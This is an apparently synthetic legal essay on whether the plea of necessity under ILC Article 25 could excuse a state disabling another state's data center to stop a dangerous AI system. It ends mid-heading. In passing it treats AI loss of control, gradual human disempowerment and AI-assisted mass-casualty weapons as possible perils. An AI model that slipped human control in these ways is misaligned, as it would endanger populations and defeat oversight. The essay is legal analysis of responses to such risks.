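# Weighing essential interests when a state disables another state's data centers to stop a dangerous AI system

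## Article 25 and the shutdown it would have to excuse

A data center is one or more buildings full of servers that run software for customers who may be anywhere in the world. Data centers run large AI systems, but they also hold tax records and hospital files and process card payments, sometimes on the same site. Suppose an AI system in one country threatened to cause an AI catastrophe in another, meaning mass death, the collapse of essential services or a lasting loss of human control. The threatened state might want the servers shut down before the host state consented. International law normally forbids a state to disable a data center in another state, which means making all or part of it stop working without that state's consent. But the law also provides a defence, called the plea of necessity, for a state that breaks an obligation to save something vital from disaster.

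The usual statement of the plea is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that writes down and develops international law. Its Articles carry weight, although they are not a treaty, because governments and courts take most of them to reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. The Commission adopted the Articles together with an official explanation, the Commentary.

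### The case of States A, H and T

In a hypothetical case, State A, the acting state, has strong evidence that an AI system in State H, the host state, is about to cause a catastrophe. The system runs in Hall 1 of a three-hall campus. Hall 2 holds State H's tax and benefit systems and the records of 40 hospitals. Hall 3 serves banks that handle 30% of the country's card payments, and it also stores the backup land registry of State T, an uninvolved third state.

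State A remotely cuts the power to the whole campus for 72 hours. This causes no physical damage, and the servers start again when the power returns. State H never consented, but it need not have done anything wrong. Its government may simply have found the evidence unconvincing.

### The wrong

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. The shutdown is attributable to State A because its own officials cut the power. State A cannot defend the shutdown by saying it meant well. The International Law Commission explains in the Commentary that only the act matters, unless the particular obligation depends on a state of mind. A warrant from State A's own courts would not help either, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether an act is internationally wrongful.

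The obligation most clearly at issue is State A's duty to respect State H's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory and what stands there. Governments disagree about how much remote interference breaches that duty. According to Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to systems on foreign soil is enough, so State A would be in breach before it cut the power. Kurosaki describes most Western states as requiring physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. Three days without power is a loss of functionality in any ordinary sense, and interrupting benefit payments interferes with a clearly governmental function.

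Canada's national position, its published statement of how international law applies to cyber operations, supports the same conclusion. The statement is in the database of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Canada accepts that disabling infrastructure in another state may violate that state's territorial sovereignty. It exempts negligible effects, but an outage across 40 hospitals' records is hardly negligible.

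The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) denies that sovereignty is by itself a rule that cyber conduct can break. According to Visek's *International Law and Cyberspace* (2024), the United States took the position in 2016 that remote operations on devices abroad are not automatically unlawful. The UK government did, however, list undermining another state's financial system and targeting its essential medical services among the operations that could break a different rule, the ban on intervening in another state's internal affairs. That ban requires coercion, and State A could reply that it wanted an AI system off and was not forcing any policy on State H. If that reply succeeded, there would be no breach on the British view, and so nothing for Article 25 to excuse.

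Unlike Britain, most NATO members treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can violate, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarizes a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. So it is fair to start by assuming that State A has broken an obligation it owes to State H.

### What the defence does, and why it has to be this one

Article 25 is one of six defences that the International Law Commission groups together as circumstances precluding wrongfulness. Each works much like a defence in a criminal trial, in that the law does not treat the state's otherwise wrongful conduct as wrongful on the particular facts. Once State H has shown the breach, the burden of justifying it falls on State A. The Commission notes that often only the state making the plea knows the facts that might excuse the breach.

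The other five defences do not fit State A. State H has not consented. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and countermeasures require an earlier wrong by the state they target; the case supposes neither. Force majeure covers conduct that a state could not avoid. Distress covers an official who acts to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. Necessity requires no earlier wrong by State H, which makes it useful when the danger comes from a machine rather than a government.

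Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, describes a similar hypothetical case. Malware is causing sudden pressure swings in a Norwegian gas pipeline, which may burst within hours. Specialists trace the malware to a server near Moscow whose owner they cannot identify, and Norway could probably stop the attack by destroying the server remotely. Norway's government holds that necessity can excuse such a step. Lahmann writes that France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland also accept the plea in principle for cyber emergencies. Norway's own example is a server that somebody is using for an unlawful cyber operation. A dangerous AI system may not fit that example, but it could still fall under the Norwegian statement, which extends to a peril "whether cyber in nature or not".

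A successful plea of necessity would excuse State A's breach only while the emergency lasted, and the International Law Commission describes such defences as "a shield rather than a sword". The obligation itself stays in force, and under Article 27 State A would have to comply with it again once the emergency ended. If State A had made the AI system permanently safe after 20 hours, it would need another justification for keeping the hospitals and banks offline for the remaining 52 hours.

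Article 27 also leaves open whether State A must pay for material losses even if its plea succeeds. The Commission left this open because a state could otherwise shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent one. It set no formula, and expected the state making the plea to agree on the amount with the states affected.

### The text of Article 25

Article 25 has two paragraphs. In outline:

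1. A state may not plead necessity to excuse an act unless the act
   - (a) is its only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril; and
   - (b) does not in turn "seriously impair" an essential interest of any state to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
2. In any case, a state may not plead necessity if
   - (a) the obligation itself excludes the plea; or
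   - (b) the state has contributed to the situation of necessity.

State A must meet both conditions in paragraph 1 and avoid both exclusions in paragraph 2, or its plea fails, however strong the rest of its case. Paragraph 2(a) bars the plea under, for example, certain humanitarian treaties for armed conflict, which states wrote with emergencies in mind.

The International Law Commission worded Article 25 negatively ("may not … unless") to mark the plea of necessity as exceptional and to guard against abuse. The classic example of abuse was Germany's plea of necessity when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914. Some governments doubted that careful drafting would be enough. As Lahmann recounts, the United Kingdom objected in 1998 that the plea "would be open to very serious abuse".

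An interest on either side of this test is essential if it is important enough in all the circumstances, even if the state's survival is not at stake. A peril is grave and imminent if it is severe, close or certain to occur, and supported by evidence rather than fear alone. The words "seriously impair" in paragraph 1(b) set the degree of harm to others that defeats the plea. Lawyers dispute whether this is a fixed limit or whether the harm should be weighed against the catastrophe averted.

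We assume from here on that State A has met two of the plea's requirements. Under the "only way" condition, State A must have had no other lawful means of averting the peril, even a more costly or less convenient one. It also must not have played a substantial part in causing the emergency, for instance by building the dangerous system itself. Because the plea never covers more than the emergency strictly requires, these assumptions mean that State A had no way to stop only Hall 1.

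The International Court of Justice accepted the plea of necessity as customary law in 1997. Hungary had abandoned work on dams on the Danube that it had promised in a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia, and it argued that ecological necessity excused the breach. The Court held that customary law allows the plea only in exceptional cases, that a state must satisfy all the conditions together, and that the state is "not the sole judge" of whether it has done so. It found that Hungary had not satisfied them. State A's sincere belief that it meets the conditions would therefore not settle the matter, because a court, if one has jurisdiction, could look at the same evidence and disagree.

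In its 1997 judgment, the International Court of Justice worked from an earlier draft from 1980, so it did not quite endorse the present text. That draft protected an essential interest "of the State" making the plea, and weighed against it only harm to the state to which the obligation was owed. In 2001 the Commission widened both sides to include the interests of the international community as a whole. A state that shut down an AI system to protect humanity at large would be relying on the wider version, which the 1997 judgment supports less directly.

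### Where the plea stops

If State A sent aircraft to bomb Hall 1, the attack would fall under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other. In paragraph 21 of the Commentary on Article 25, the International Law Commission explains that the plea of necessity is not meant for conduct that the basic rules already regulate, and it singles out the rules on force. *Use of force*, an entry in CCDCOE's legal database, lists the exceptions to those rules as authorization by the UN Security Council, self-defence, and the consent of the state on whose territory the force is used. State A would have to justify the bombing under one of these exceptions.

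Under Article 26, no circumstance precluding wrongfulness can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. The Commission's list of such norms includes the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, but does not cover every lesser use of force. State A might therefore argue that firing a single missile into an unstaffed hall falls short of aggression. Even if that argument overcame Article 26, State A would still face the objection in paragraph 21.

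Older incidents are less permissive than they look. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a privately owned vessel that was supplying insurgents in Canada. The International Law Commission treats the affair as one of necessity, but from a time when the law on force had "a quite different basis". In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground off Cornwall and was spilling oil, and no state protested. The wreck lay outside British territorial waters but, unlike the data centers considered here, was not on another state's land.

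The 72-hour power cut is harder to classify, because nothing breaks. There is growing agreement that a cyber operation counts as force if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, physical damage, injury or death. States disagree about an operation that only makes things stop working, and the national positions collected by the CCDCOE run from one end to the other:

- Ireland's position is that force may include a "significant impairment of functionality" of critical infrastructure, with no physical damage at all.
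- France does not rule this out. It would consider, among other things, whether the military carried out the operation, how far the intrusion went and what it targeted.
- Italy calls the question controversial, though it sees a case for including the interruption of essential services.
- Israel ties force to expected damage, injury or death, and leaves room to examine the matter further.

State practice does not settle the disagreement. The CCDCOE found that, as of 2022, no victim of a non-destructive cyber operation against critical infrastructure had called it a use of force. A UN working group that finished five years of talks in July 2025 considered a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force, but The National (2026) reports that the sentence was removed after objections.

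On the Irish view, State A may be unable to plead necessity. Hall 2 and Hall 3 carry public benefits, hospital records and nearly a third of card payments, and an outage bad enough to "seriously impair" State H's essential interests under Article 25(1)(b) would often also count as force. Even governments that require physical harm count indirect consequences, so they could call the shutdown force if patients were likely to die because doctors could not open their records.

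Keeping the shutdown below the threshold of force would not make it lawful. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, Thailand's national position of July 2025 is that a cyber operation that falls short of force is still an internationally wrongful act. But State A can plead necessity only if its shutdown stays below that threshold. We assume here that it does.

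## What makes an interest essential

Article 25 uses the term "essential interest" both for what State A protects and for what State H stands to lose. Nothing in the text suggests that the term has a different meaning in each case, so a definition that helps State A will usually help State H too. For example, if State A claims that its own electricity grid is an essential interest, it would find it hard to deny that State H's grid is one.

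The International Law Commission chose not to define "essential interest". Paragraph 15 of the Commentary explains that whether an interest is essential depends on all the circumstances and "cannot be prejudged". The interest may belong to a state and its people or to the international community as a whole. Paragraph 14 gives examples of states pleading necessity to protect the environment, to preserve the state and its people in a public emergency, and to keep civilians safe. Several of these disputes never reached a court.

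### From survival to essential services

Older writers set a much higher bar for pleading necessity. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, traces the plea to early authorities on the law of nations such as Hugo Grotius and Emer de Vattel, who treated necessity as a state's natural right to preserve itself. In Vattel's example, a nation that had run out of food could compel its neighbours to sell their surplus at a fair price, and could take it by force if they refused. On this view nobody had to compare the harm on each side, because a state's survival came before any injury it caused to another.

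Nineteenth-century governments argued in similar terms. In 1829 Mexico, expecting a Spanish attack, detained a British ship, the *Chichester*, to stop it carrying news to the Spanish squadron. Herbert Jenner, a legal adviser to the British Crown, thought Mexico was entitled to do so because self-preservation was the first duty of every nation. In 1832 he gave similar advice about Portugal, which had taken British-owned property to supply troops putting down an insurgency. Jenner wrote of Portugal's "safety" as well as its "very existence", so even then the standard was a little looser than survival. Sloane accepts that one may doubt whether either state's existence was really in danger, but points out that both faced a threat to their security.

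The decisive change came in 1980, when Roberto Ago, the Commission's special rapporteur (the member who prepares its drafts on a topic), insisted that necessity and self-preservation were different ideas. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, reproduces the examples Ago gave of what a state might protect:

- the existence of the state itself
- its political or economic survival
- the continued functioning of its essential services
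- internal peace
- the survival of a sector of its population
- the environment of all or part of its territory

State A would cite the survival of a sector of its population as its essential interest. State H, with 40 hospitals cut off from their records, would cite the continued functioning of its essential services. Under the older doctrine, State H would have had trouble getting its interest considered at all.

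Ago added that the interest must be of exceptional importance to the state that asserts it. A fishery might therefore be essential to a small island state but marginal to a large industrial one. Similarly, a country that keeps its only land registry in one data center would lose more if that center were disabled than a country with three copies elsewhere.

That same year, the Commission adopted a draft based on Ago's work. Its 1980 report justified strict conditions partly on the ground that the state that suffers may be innocent, but it did not return to survival as the test of an essential interest. The Commission's final text of 2001 also did not limit essential interests to survival.

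Manton records that in 1980 Mongolia and C. W. Pinto, who was then chairing the Commission, criticized the new term as too vague. Manton replies that nobody could make it much more precise, because states differ in what matters to them and judges are badly placed to correct them. He compares it to Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a government suspend some rights in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation". When Manton wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had never rejected a government's claim that such an emergency existed. It concentrated on whether the government's measures were strictly required. Manton expects courts to handle necessity the same way, deferring to states on what is essential and enforcing the other conditions more firmly.

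This answer works better for State A's part of the test than for State H's. A court that accepts State A's description of its interest can still hold State A to the other conditions of Article 25. Once the court accepts State H's description, the main question left is whether the impairment was serious. Deferring generously to both governments would therefore tend to defeat the plea.

Sloane's more basic objection is that the Commission's precedents do not support its broader definition. Before the arbitrations over Argentina's financial crisis, he writes, no plea of necessity had succeeded on the merits outside self-preservation. This is a fair criticism of the Commission's account of history, but it describes today's law less well, because the International Court of Justice endorsed a broader view in 1997 and several governments have since based their cyber policies on it.

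### The Danube dams

In the treaty behind the 1997 case, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a system of dams and locks on the Danube together. The main works were planned for Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. The two governments wanted electricity, easier navigation and protection from floods. Hungary, under heavy public criticism at home, suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. It feared for the groundwater and wetlands around Gabčíkovo, and for the riverside wells that supply much of Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia went ahead by diverting the river on its own territory. After Slovakia became independent in 1993, it and Hungary took the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

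In paragraph 53 of its judgment, which Manton quotes, the Court had "no difficulty in acknowledging" that Hungary's concerns for the natural environment in the affected region related to an essential interest. Hungary did not have to show that the dams threatened its existence as a state, because the Court relied on the Commission's view that essential interests are not limited to matters of existence.

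Hungary still lost, because the Court thought the dangers too uncertain, was not convinced that abandoning the project was the only option, and found that Hungary had helped bring the situation about. The finding on essential interest therefore made no difference to the result, and the Court reached it in a few lines. The Court also accepted only that the *kind* of interest qualified, not that any damage to a wetland would be enough. Even so, the finding is the clearest statement on the point from the highest court to have considered it, and it is incompatible with a rule that only a state's survival counts as an essential interest.

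### Debts, taxes and economic collapse

Courts and tribunals have had more difficulty deciding whether financial interests are essential. In the *Russian Indemnity* case of 1912, the Ottoman Empire argued that financial difficulties excused its delay in paying a debt to Russia. The arbitrators accepted that such a defence might exist in principle. But they said it would be a "manifest exaggeration", in the International Law Commission's translation, to claim that paying about 6 million francs would have imperilled the Empire's existence or seriously endangered its position. Manton notes that during the same period the Empire was borrowing at favourable rates and paying down a public debt put at 350 million francs, nearly 60 times the disputed sum.

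Manton uses the case to distinguish the importance of an interest from the severity of the danger to it. The Ottoman government could plausibly have argued that its economic stability was essential, but not that this payment put that stability in grave peril.

Sloane lists the *M/V Saiga* case among the modern disputes involving necessity. Guinea had arrested a tanker that was selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast, and sought to justify enforcing its customs laws beyond its territorial sea. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found no evidence of a grave and imminent peril to Guinea's essential interests. It added that extending the customs laws that far was not the only way to protect Guinea's interest in maximizing its tax revenue, however essential that interest might be. The tribunal left open whether revenue can be an essential interest. State H could still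 argue that its tax system is one, but it would have to show more than a few days of late payments.

The sharpest disagreement arose from Argentina's crisis of 2001 and 2002. Argentina defaulted on its debts, ended the peso's one-to-one link with the dollar, and stopped gas companies from charging customers at dollar rates. American investors in those companies brought claims under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. Argentina pleaded necessity in each case, and arbitrators who were looking at the same crisis came to different conclusions:

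- **CMS (2005).** The tribunal accepted that an economic crisis could in principle engage an essential interest. It rejected the plea after finding that this crisis, though severe, fell short of "total collapse".
- **LG&E (2006).** The tribunal held that essential interests are not limited to those concerning the state's existence. It relieved Argentina of liability for about 17 months, mainly under an emergency clause in the treaty, and considered that Article 25 supported the same result.
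- **Enron and Sempra (both 2007).** The tribunals accepted that an economic crisis might qualify, then rejected the plea because the crisis had not threatened the "very existence of the State and its independence".

Manton argues that the CMS, Enron and Sempra tribunals confused an essential interest with the state's existence. The LG&E position fits better with Ago's list and with the judgment on the Danube dams. Annulment committees set aside the Enron and Sempra awards in 2010, but on other grounds. The CMS tribunal's reasoning is easier to defend if it is read as being about the peril, since how close an economy came to collapse bears on how grave the danger was. Manton observes that tribunals have tended to conflate these two conditions.

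Later tribunals mostly took the broader view. The *Suez* tribunal (2010) held that water and sewage services for nearly ten million people in and around Buenos Aires were an essential interest, because their health and well-being depended on them. The *Total* tribunal (2010) was willing to include electricity at affordable prices, and the *Impregilo* tribunal (2011) referred to the state's ability to provide for the fundamental needs of its population. The *Suez* and *Impregilo* tribunals still rejected Argentina's plea, finding that the country had contributed to its own crisis.

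The survival test from Enron and Sempra could exclude the interests of both states. If only threats to a state's existence counted, an AI system expected to kill 50,000 people in State A might not qualify, since a large state would survive the loss. State H would also have no essential interest to weigh against State A's, because no state ceases to exist when its hospitals and banks lose their servers for 72 hours. If the AI system did threaten State A's existence, the test would leave State A with a strong plea and State H with almost no answer to it. The broader definition lets both governments describe what they stand to lose.

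The category of essential interests has limits. In *Von Pezold v Zimbabwe* (2015), foreign landowners sought compensation after settlers and war veterans occupied their farms. The tribunal found that the only essential interest at stake was the political survival of the president and the government, who relied on the occupiers' support. That was not an interest of Zimbabwe as a whole. As Manton recounts, the tribunal looked at how the country had behaved. The government had declared no state of emergency, voters had rejected the land reforms in a referendum, and the police could have controlled the occupations. The absence of a declared emergency was evidence, but it was not decisive. A court could look for similar evidence in State H, such as a law that designates hospital records as critical infrastructure or a plan for restoring them first after an outage.

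### What governments have listed

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects the national positions of eight governments on the use of this defence in cyber operations. Most restate Article 25 without saying which interests they regard as essential, but the Netherlands and Germany are more specific.

The Dutch government wrote in 2019 that services such as the electricity grid, water supply and banking system "certainly" qualify as essential interests. The words "such as" leave room for others, so the absence of hospitals from the list means little. The government treated the severity of the consequences as a separate question. Damage need not be physical, and a severe shock to the financial markets or the loss of virtually the whole internet could be enough, but an "impediment or inconvenience" could not. Manton finds the same distinction between the kind of interest and the degree of harm in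 the *Russian Indemnity* case. For example, an hour-long outage of one bank's website would not be serious enough, even though banking is always the right kind of interest.

Germany's 2021 position gives two ways to identify an essential interest. One is by the type of infrastructure under threat and its relevance for the state as a whole, so some critical infrastructure may not qualify. The other is by the type of harm. Germany regards protecting its citizens from serious physical harm as essential whether or not critical infrastructure is involved.

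The harm route could matter a good deal to State A, because an AI system might endanger people without disrupting any power station or bank. Germany describes the harm as the consequence of a foreign state's cyber operation, but in the hypothetical case no government is attacking anyone. This difference should not rule out the harm route. Germany offers the two routes as examples, and its citizens' lives would presumably matter just as much to it if the danger came from a private company's software.

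Germany also warns against assuming an essential interest "prematurely", and says that the more an interest matters to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril has to be. Under this sliding scale, a modest threat to the national grid might justify action where a larger threat to a regional tax office would not. Germany applies the scale only to the state making the plea, but State H could reasonably argue that it should apply to State H's own losses as well.

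In its February 2024 position, the Czech Republic does not list essential interests, but it agrees with the Dutch and German governments that the damage need not be physical. It would also allow a state to act before anyone has worked out the total damage. These views help State H as much as State A, because three days without hospital records may leave every machine intact, and nobody may know for weeks how many patients suffered.

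All these governments were describing when they themselves might act, so they had a strong incentive to define essential interests broadly. None was responding to a complaint from a state whose hospitals it had taken offline. Their positions are still useful evidence against them. The Netherlands has said that banking is certainly essential, so it would struggle to deny this to a host state whose banks it had disrupted.

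### Similar terms

Many trade and investment treaties let a state protect its "essential security interests", including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the treaty at issue in the Argentine cases. These clauses limit what the treaty requires, so a state that meets their terms has not broken the treaty and does not need Article 25 to excuse its conduct. Some also leave part of the judgement to the state, which Article 25 does not. The General Agreement, for example, refers to action that a state "considers necessary".

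The CMS tribunal treated the treaty clause and the customary plea as if they were much the same, and the committee that reviewed its award in 2007 criticized it for doing so. Decisions about "essential security interests" are therefore an uncertain guide to Article 25. State A's duty to respect State H's sovereignty comes from customary law and has no such clause. Article 25 also does not require the interest to concern security, so Hungary could rely on its groundwater.

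France's 2019 position refers to protecting a "vital interest". The phrase sounds closer to survival than "essential interest" does, but France does not explain whether it intends a stricter test. It also says that its response must not seriously harm a vital interest of the other state. If "vital" is narrower than "essential", it equally narrows the interests that the responding state and State H can invoke.

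An advantage is something a state wants but can do without. State A may want its companies to stay ahead in AI, and State H may want the tax receipts and prestige of hosting a leading system in Hall 1. Neither interest is essential merely because the industry is large or the government cares about it. Keeping the system running could become an essential interest if people came to depend on it for something basic, such as dispatching State H's ambulance crews.

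### Working criteria

The following criteria synthesize the Commentary, the decided cases and the national positions. No court has adopted them as a set. They apply in the same way to State A and State H.

1. **Identify what people would lose.** The interest is the medical care, drinking water, payments or lives that depend on a system, and seldom the building or the software itself. A data center is important because of what runs in it.
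2. **Ask whose interest it is.** It must belong to the state and its people, or to the international community. The political survival of a government does not qualify, and a company's profits do not qualify on their own.
3. **Ask how basic it is to this particular state.** Survival is not required. The interest should concern people's safety or fundamental needs, a habitable environment, or the working of the state and its economy. A service may be essential in one country and replaceable in another.
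4. **Look for evidence from before the dispute.** Laws, emergency plans and past spending show what a state treated as essential when it had no case to win. A lack of such evidence weakens the claim without defeating it.
5. **Leave the amount of harm for later.** Whether an interest is essential is one question, and how badly an event would damage it is another. For State A the amount of harm goes to whether the peril was grave, and for State H it goes to whether the impairment was serious. State H's payment system can be essential even if a ten-minute interruption to it would not defeat State A's plea.

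## Averting an AI catastrophe as an interest of the acting state

To satisfy Article 25(1)(a), State A has to name an interest and show that the shutdown protected it from a grave and imminent peril. Its argument has three premises:

1. State A has an essential interest in protecting its population, the working of the state and its critical services.
2. The AI system in Hall 1 gravely and imminently threatens at least one of these.
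3. Disabling the data center safeguards the threatened interest.

If all three are true and State A had no other way to act, State A satisfies paragraph 1(a). It would still have to address the harm to State H under paragraph 1(b).

Few would dispute that a state has an essential interest in keeping its people alive, but a government could use "AI catastrophe" to mean anything from human extinction to losing a technological race. State A needs evidence about what the system in Hall 1 is about to do, but most evidence about dangerous AI concerns what such systems might do one day.

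### A ladder of harms

State A might cite these harms, from most to least severe: extinction or a permanent loss of human control, mass casualties, the collapse of payment systems or the power grid, a large economic loss, and a rival's strategic lead. Only harm to State A and its own people counts here, because danger to people in other states raises the separate question of acting for the international community.

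Extinction would end State A along with everyone in it, so preventing it would meet even the survival test that the Enron and Sempra tribunals applied to Argentina. State A's interest in preventing a loss of control is essential only if the AI system runs, or could seize, something on which the country depends, such as its power grid or its armed forces. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control more broadly. Its definition covers any autonomous AI system that people cannot reliably steer, keep within limits or switch off, which could include a program whose only harm is sending spam.

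An AI catastrophe could threaten a state's essential interests without killing anyone. Steven Kelly, a researcher interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's newsletter *Q&A* (2026), describes national security as protecting a society's ability to govern itself. A government that could no longer direct its own institutions would have lost that ability, and Roberto Ago lists the political survival of the state among its essential interests.

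Humans might also lose control gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour and judgement, even without a coordinated grab for power by AI systems. State A's interest in preventing this would be as essential as its interest in preventing a sudden takeover. But the plea of necessity is poorly suited to this kind of danger, because no single data center would be causing the harm and State A could not identify when it became imminent.

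Mass casualties could come from a weapon that AI helped to build or from a cyberattack on targets such as water treatment plants. Germany's national position treats protecting citizens from serious physical harm as essential for every state, so preventing these casualties is an essential interest, and the number of deaths affects how grave the peril is. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with an AI-generated virus that escaped by accident and caused a global pandemic. A pandemic would clearly be a grave peril. It is harder to say whether a system that might kill a dozen people poses one, although the state has the same kind of interest in protecting them.

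Preventing a collapse of payments or power is also clearly an essential interest. The Dutch government names both banking and the electricity grid, and Germany accepts that large-scale functional impairments can make a peril grave without any physical injury. State A should be careful how it argues this, though, because its own shutdown stops 30% of State H's card payments for three days. If State A claims that a three-day interruption of payments is a disaster, State H can use the same claim against the shutdown.

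A large economic loss does not necessarily threaten an essential interest. Suppose the AI system were about to wipe 2% off State A's annual output through bad trades. People would still get their wages and medical treatment. The essential interest is in a working economy, and an economy can keep working despite a large loss. If the loss stopped banks from opening or the government from paying pensions, State A could again point to the collapse of a basic service. Courts have left some room for states to invoke financial hardship. In a 1939 case, Greece cited its serious budgetary and monetary situation to explain why it had not paid a Belgian company. The International Law Commission reads the judgment as implicitly accepting that such an excuse can exist, although the court did not decide whether Greece had one.

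Keeping a rival from gaining a strategic lead in AI is not an essential interest, because staying ahead is only an advantage. State A could answer that a rival with much stronger AI might later disarm or coerce it. That would make the claim about survival, which is an essential interest, but the danger would then depend on a foreign government's future decision to attack, and the rules on force and self-defence already deal with threats of attack. Kelly also distinguishes between strategic competition and loss of control, saying that loss of control "isn't about one country gaining advantage over another".

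A court might suspect that State A was presenting a competitor's success as a catastrophe. State A's own conduct would be useful evidence. If it kept running an equally capable system at home with no better safeguards, it probably feared the competitor rather than the danger. Records of earlier planning would count in its favour, because they could help show that it took the danger seriously before it had to justify a shutdown. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of such planning. In sessions held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency.

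### What State A has to prove about the peril

The International Court of Justice set out the standard of proof in paragraph 54 of its judgment on the Danube dams. The Court distinguished peril, which is a risk, from damage that has already happened, so State A need not wait for the first deaths. But the peril must be "duly established at the relevant point in time", and fear of a possible peril is not enough. The peril must also be imminent, and imminence "goes far beyond the concept of possibility".

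The Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent once the evidence shows that it is certain and inevitable. For example, investigators might find that the system in Hall 1 has planted code in State A's banks that nobody can remove and that will erase the banks' ledgers in 18 months. State A could treat that peril as imminent today. Few predictions about AI are close to this certain.

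The Court considers the situation at the time State A acted. State A would therefore not lose merely because the catastrophe never came, since a successful shutdown would have prevented it. State A also could not justify a plea based on a hunch by finding incriminating logs in Hall 1 afterwards.

State H could not defeat State A's plea of necessity merely by showing that some experts dispute the peril. In paragraph 16 of the Commentary, the International Law Commission accepts that informed experts will often differ about whether a peril exists and how grave or imminent it is, for instance in conservation or the safety of large structures. It allows "a measure of uncertainty about the future" if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. State A bears the burden of proof, and could not meet it merely by producing an expert who agrees that the peril exists.

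Hungary's loss shows most clearly how this works in practice. Hungary and Slovakia both gave the Court large amounts of scientific material, but the Court found it did not need to decide whose science was better. The feared damage around Nagymaros depended largely on how often the power station upstream would run at peak load, and the two governments had not yet settled its operating rules. Around Gabčíkovo, the damage would have come from slow natural processes. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction finished. The Court also noted that Hungary had asked to speed up the works only three months before deciding to suspend them.

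State A could fail in the same way. If its own AI safety institute had written that nobody could yet predict what the system would do, State H would cite that statement to the judges.

National positions on cyber operations make it easier for a state to prove the extent of the damage, but not much easier to prove that a danger exists. According to the statements collected by the CCDCOE, Germany does not require a state to assess the total and final damage before acting. The Netherlands sets no fixed standard for how serious the damage must be, but requires it to be "imminent and objectively verifiable".

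### Whether a 5% chance of disaster is enough

Suppose State A's best experts agree there is a 5% chance that, within a week, the system in Hall 1 will take down State A's power grid for months, killing many thousands of people. They put the chance that nothing will happen at 95%.

On a strict reading, an AI catastrophe that will probably not happen is not a peril under Article 25. The International Law Commission excludes a peril that is "merely apprehended or contingent", and an improbable event looks contingent. The Dutch government's wording supports this reading because it requires the damage itself to be imminent. So does paragraph 56 of the judgment on the Danube dams, where the Court doubted that Hungary's peril was "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'".

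On a broader reading, the risk itself is the peril. If builders found an old bomb under a hospital, and engineers who knew the type gave it a 5% chance of exploding in the next hour, nobody would call the danger to the patients merely contingent or wait for the odds to pass 50% before moving them. The Court linked the word "peril" to risk. It demanded certainty for perils that were far off, and one can infer that a danger due within the week requires less certainty.

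There is some precedent for precautionary action. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas because it feared that unrestricted hunting would exterminate the herd. Its foreign minister stressed that the ban was precautionary and pointed to the approaching hunting season. The International Law Commission cites the episode as an example of necessity. Russia's fear was well grounded, however, because everyone could see the hunters and knew when the season began. Russia also offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain.

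Under Germany's sliding scale, the more important the interest, the less grave the peril has to be. This offers State A some help, but perhaps less than it seems to. If gravity means only how bad the outcome would be, the scale makes no difference, because months without electricity would be grave at any threshold. It helps only if gravity also includes likelihood, so that a small chance of an enormous harm can be as grave as a large chance of a moderate one. "Grave peril" can have that meaning, but the German government has not said that it intends it, and it has not proposed a lower standard for imminence.

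No court has ruled on the point. The broader reading seems better when the danger is close and the risk estimate rests on evidence about the particular system, because the strict reading would forbid a state to act in a case like the hospital bomb. But the engineers know how such bombs behave, and hardly anyone understands advanced AI that well. If the 5% is just an average of expert guesses, State A has shown only that experts are worried.

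Most published figures are of that weaker sort. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They acknowledge that scientists generally agree the probability of extinction is above zero but have no consensus on what it is. They consider this enough to trigger the precautionary principle, under which states should not delay measures to prevent serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI.

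Even if they are right, the precautionary principle would not make it easier to plead necessity. It gives State H a reason to regulate its own data centers, and State A a reason to complain if State H does nothing. Article 25 sets out when a state may break an obligation it owes to others, and the Court required more than reasonable worry from Hungary, even though irreversible harm to wetlands is a classic case for precaution.

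### The evidence a government could cite

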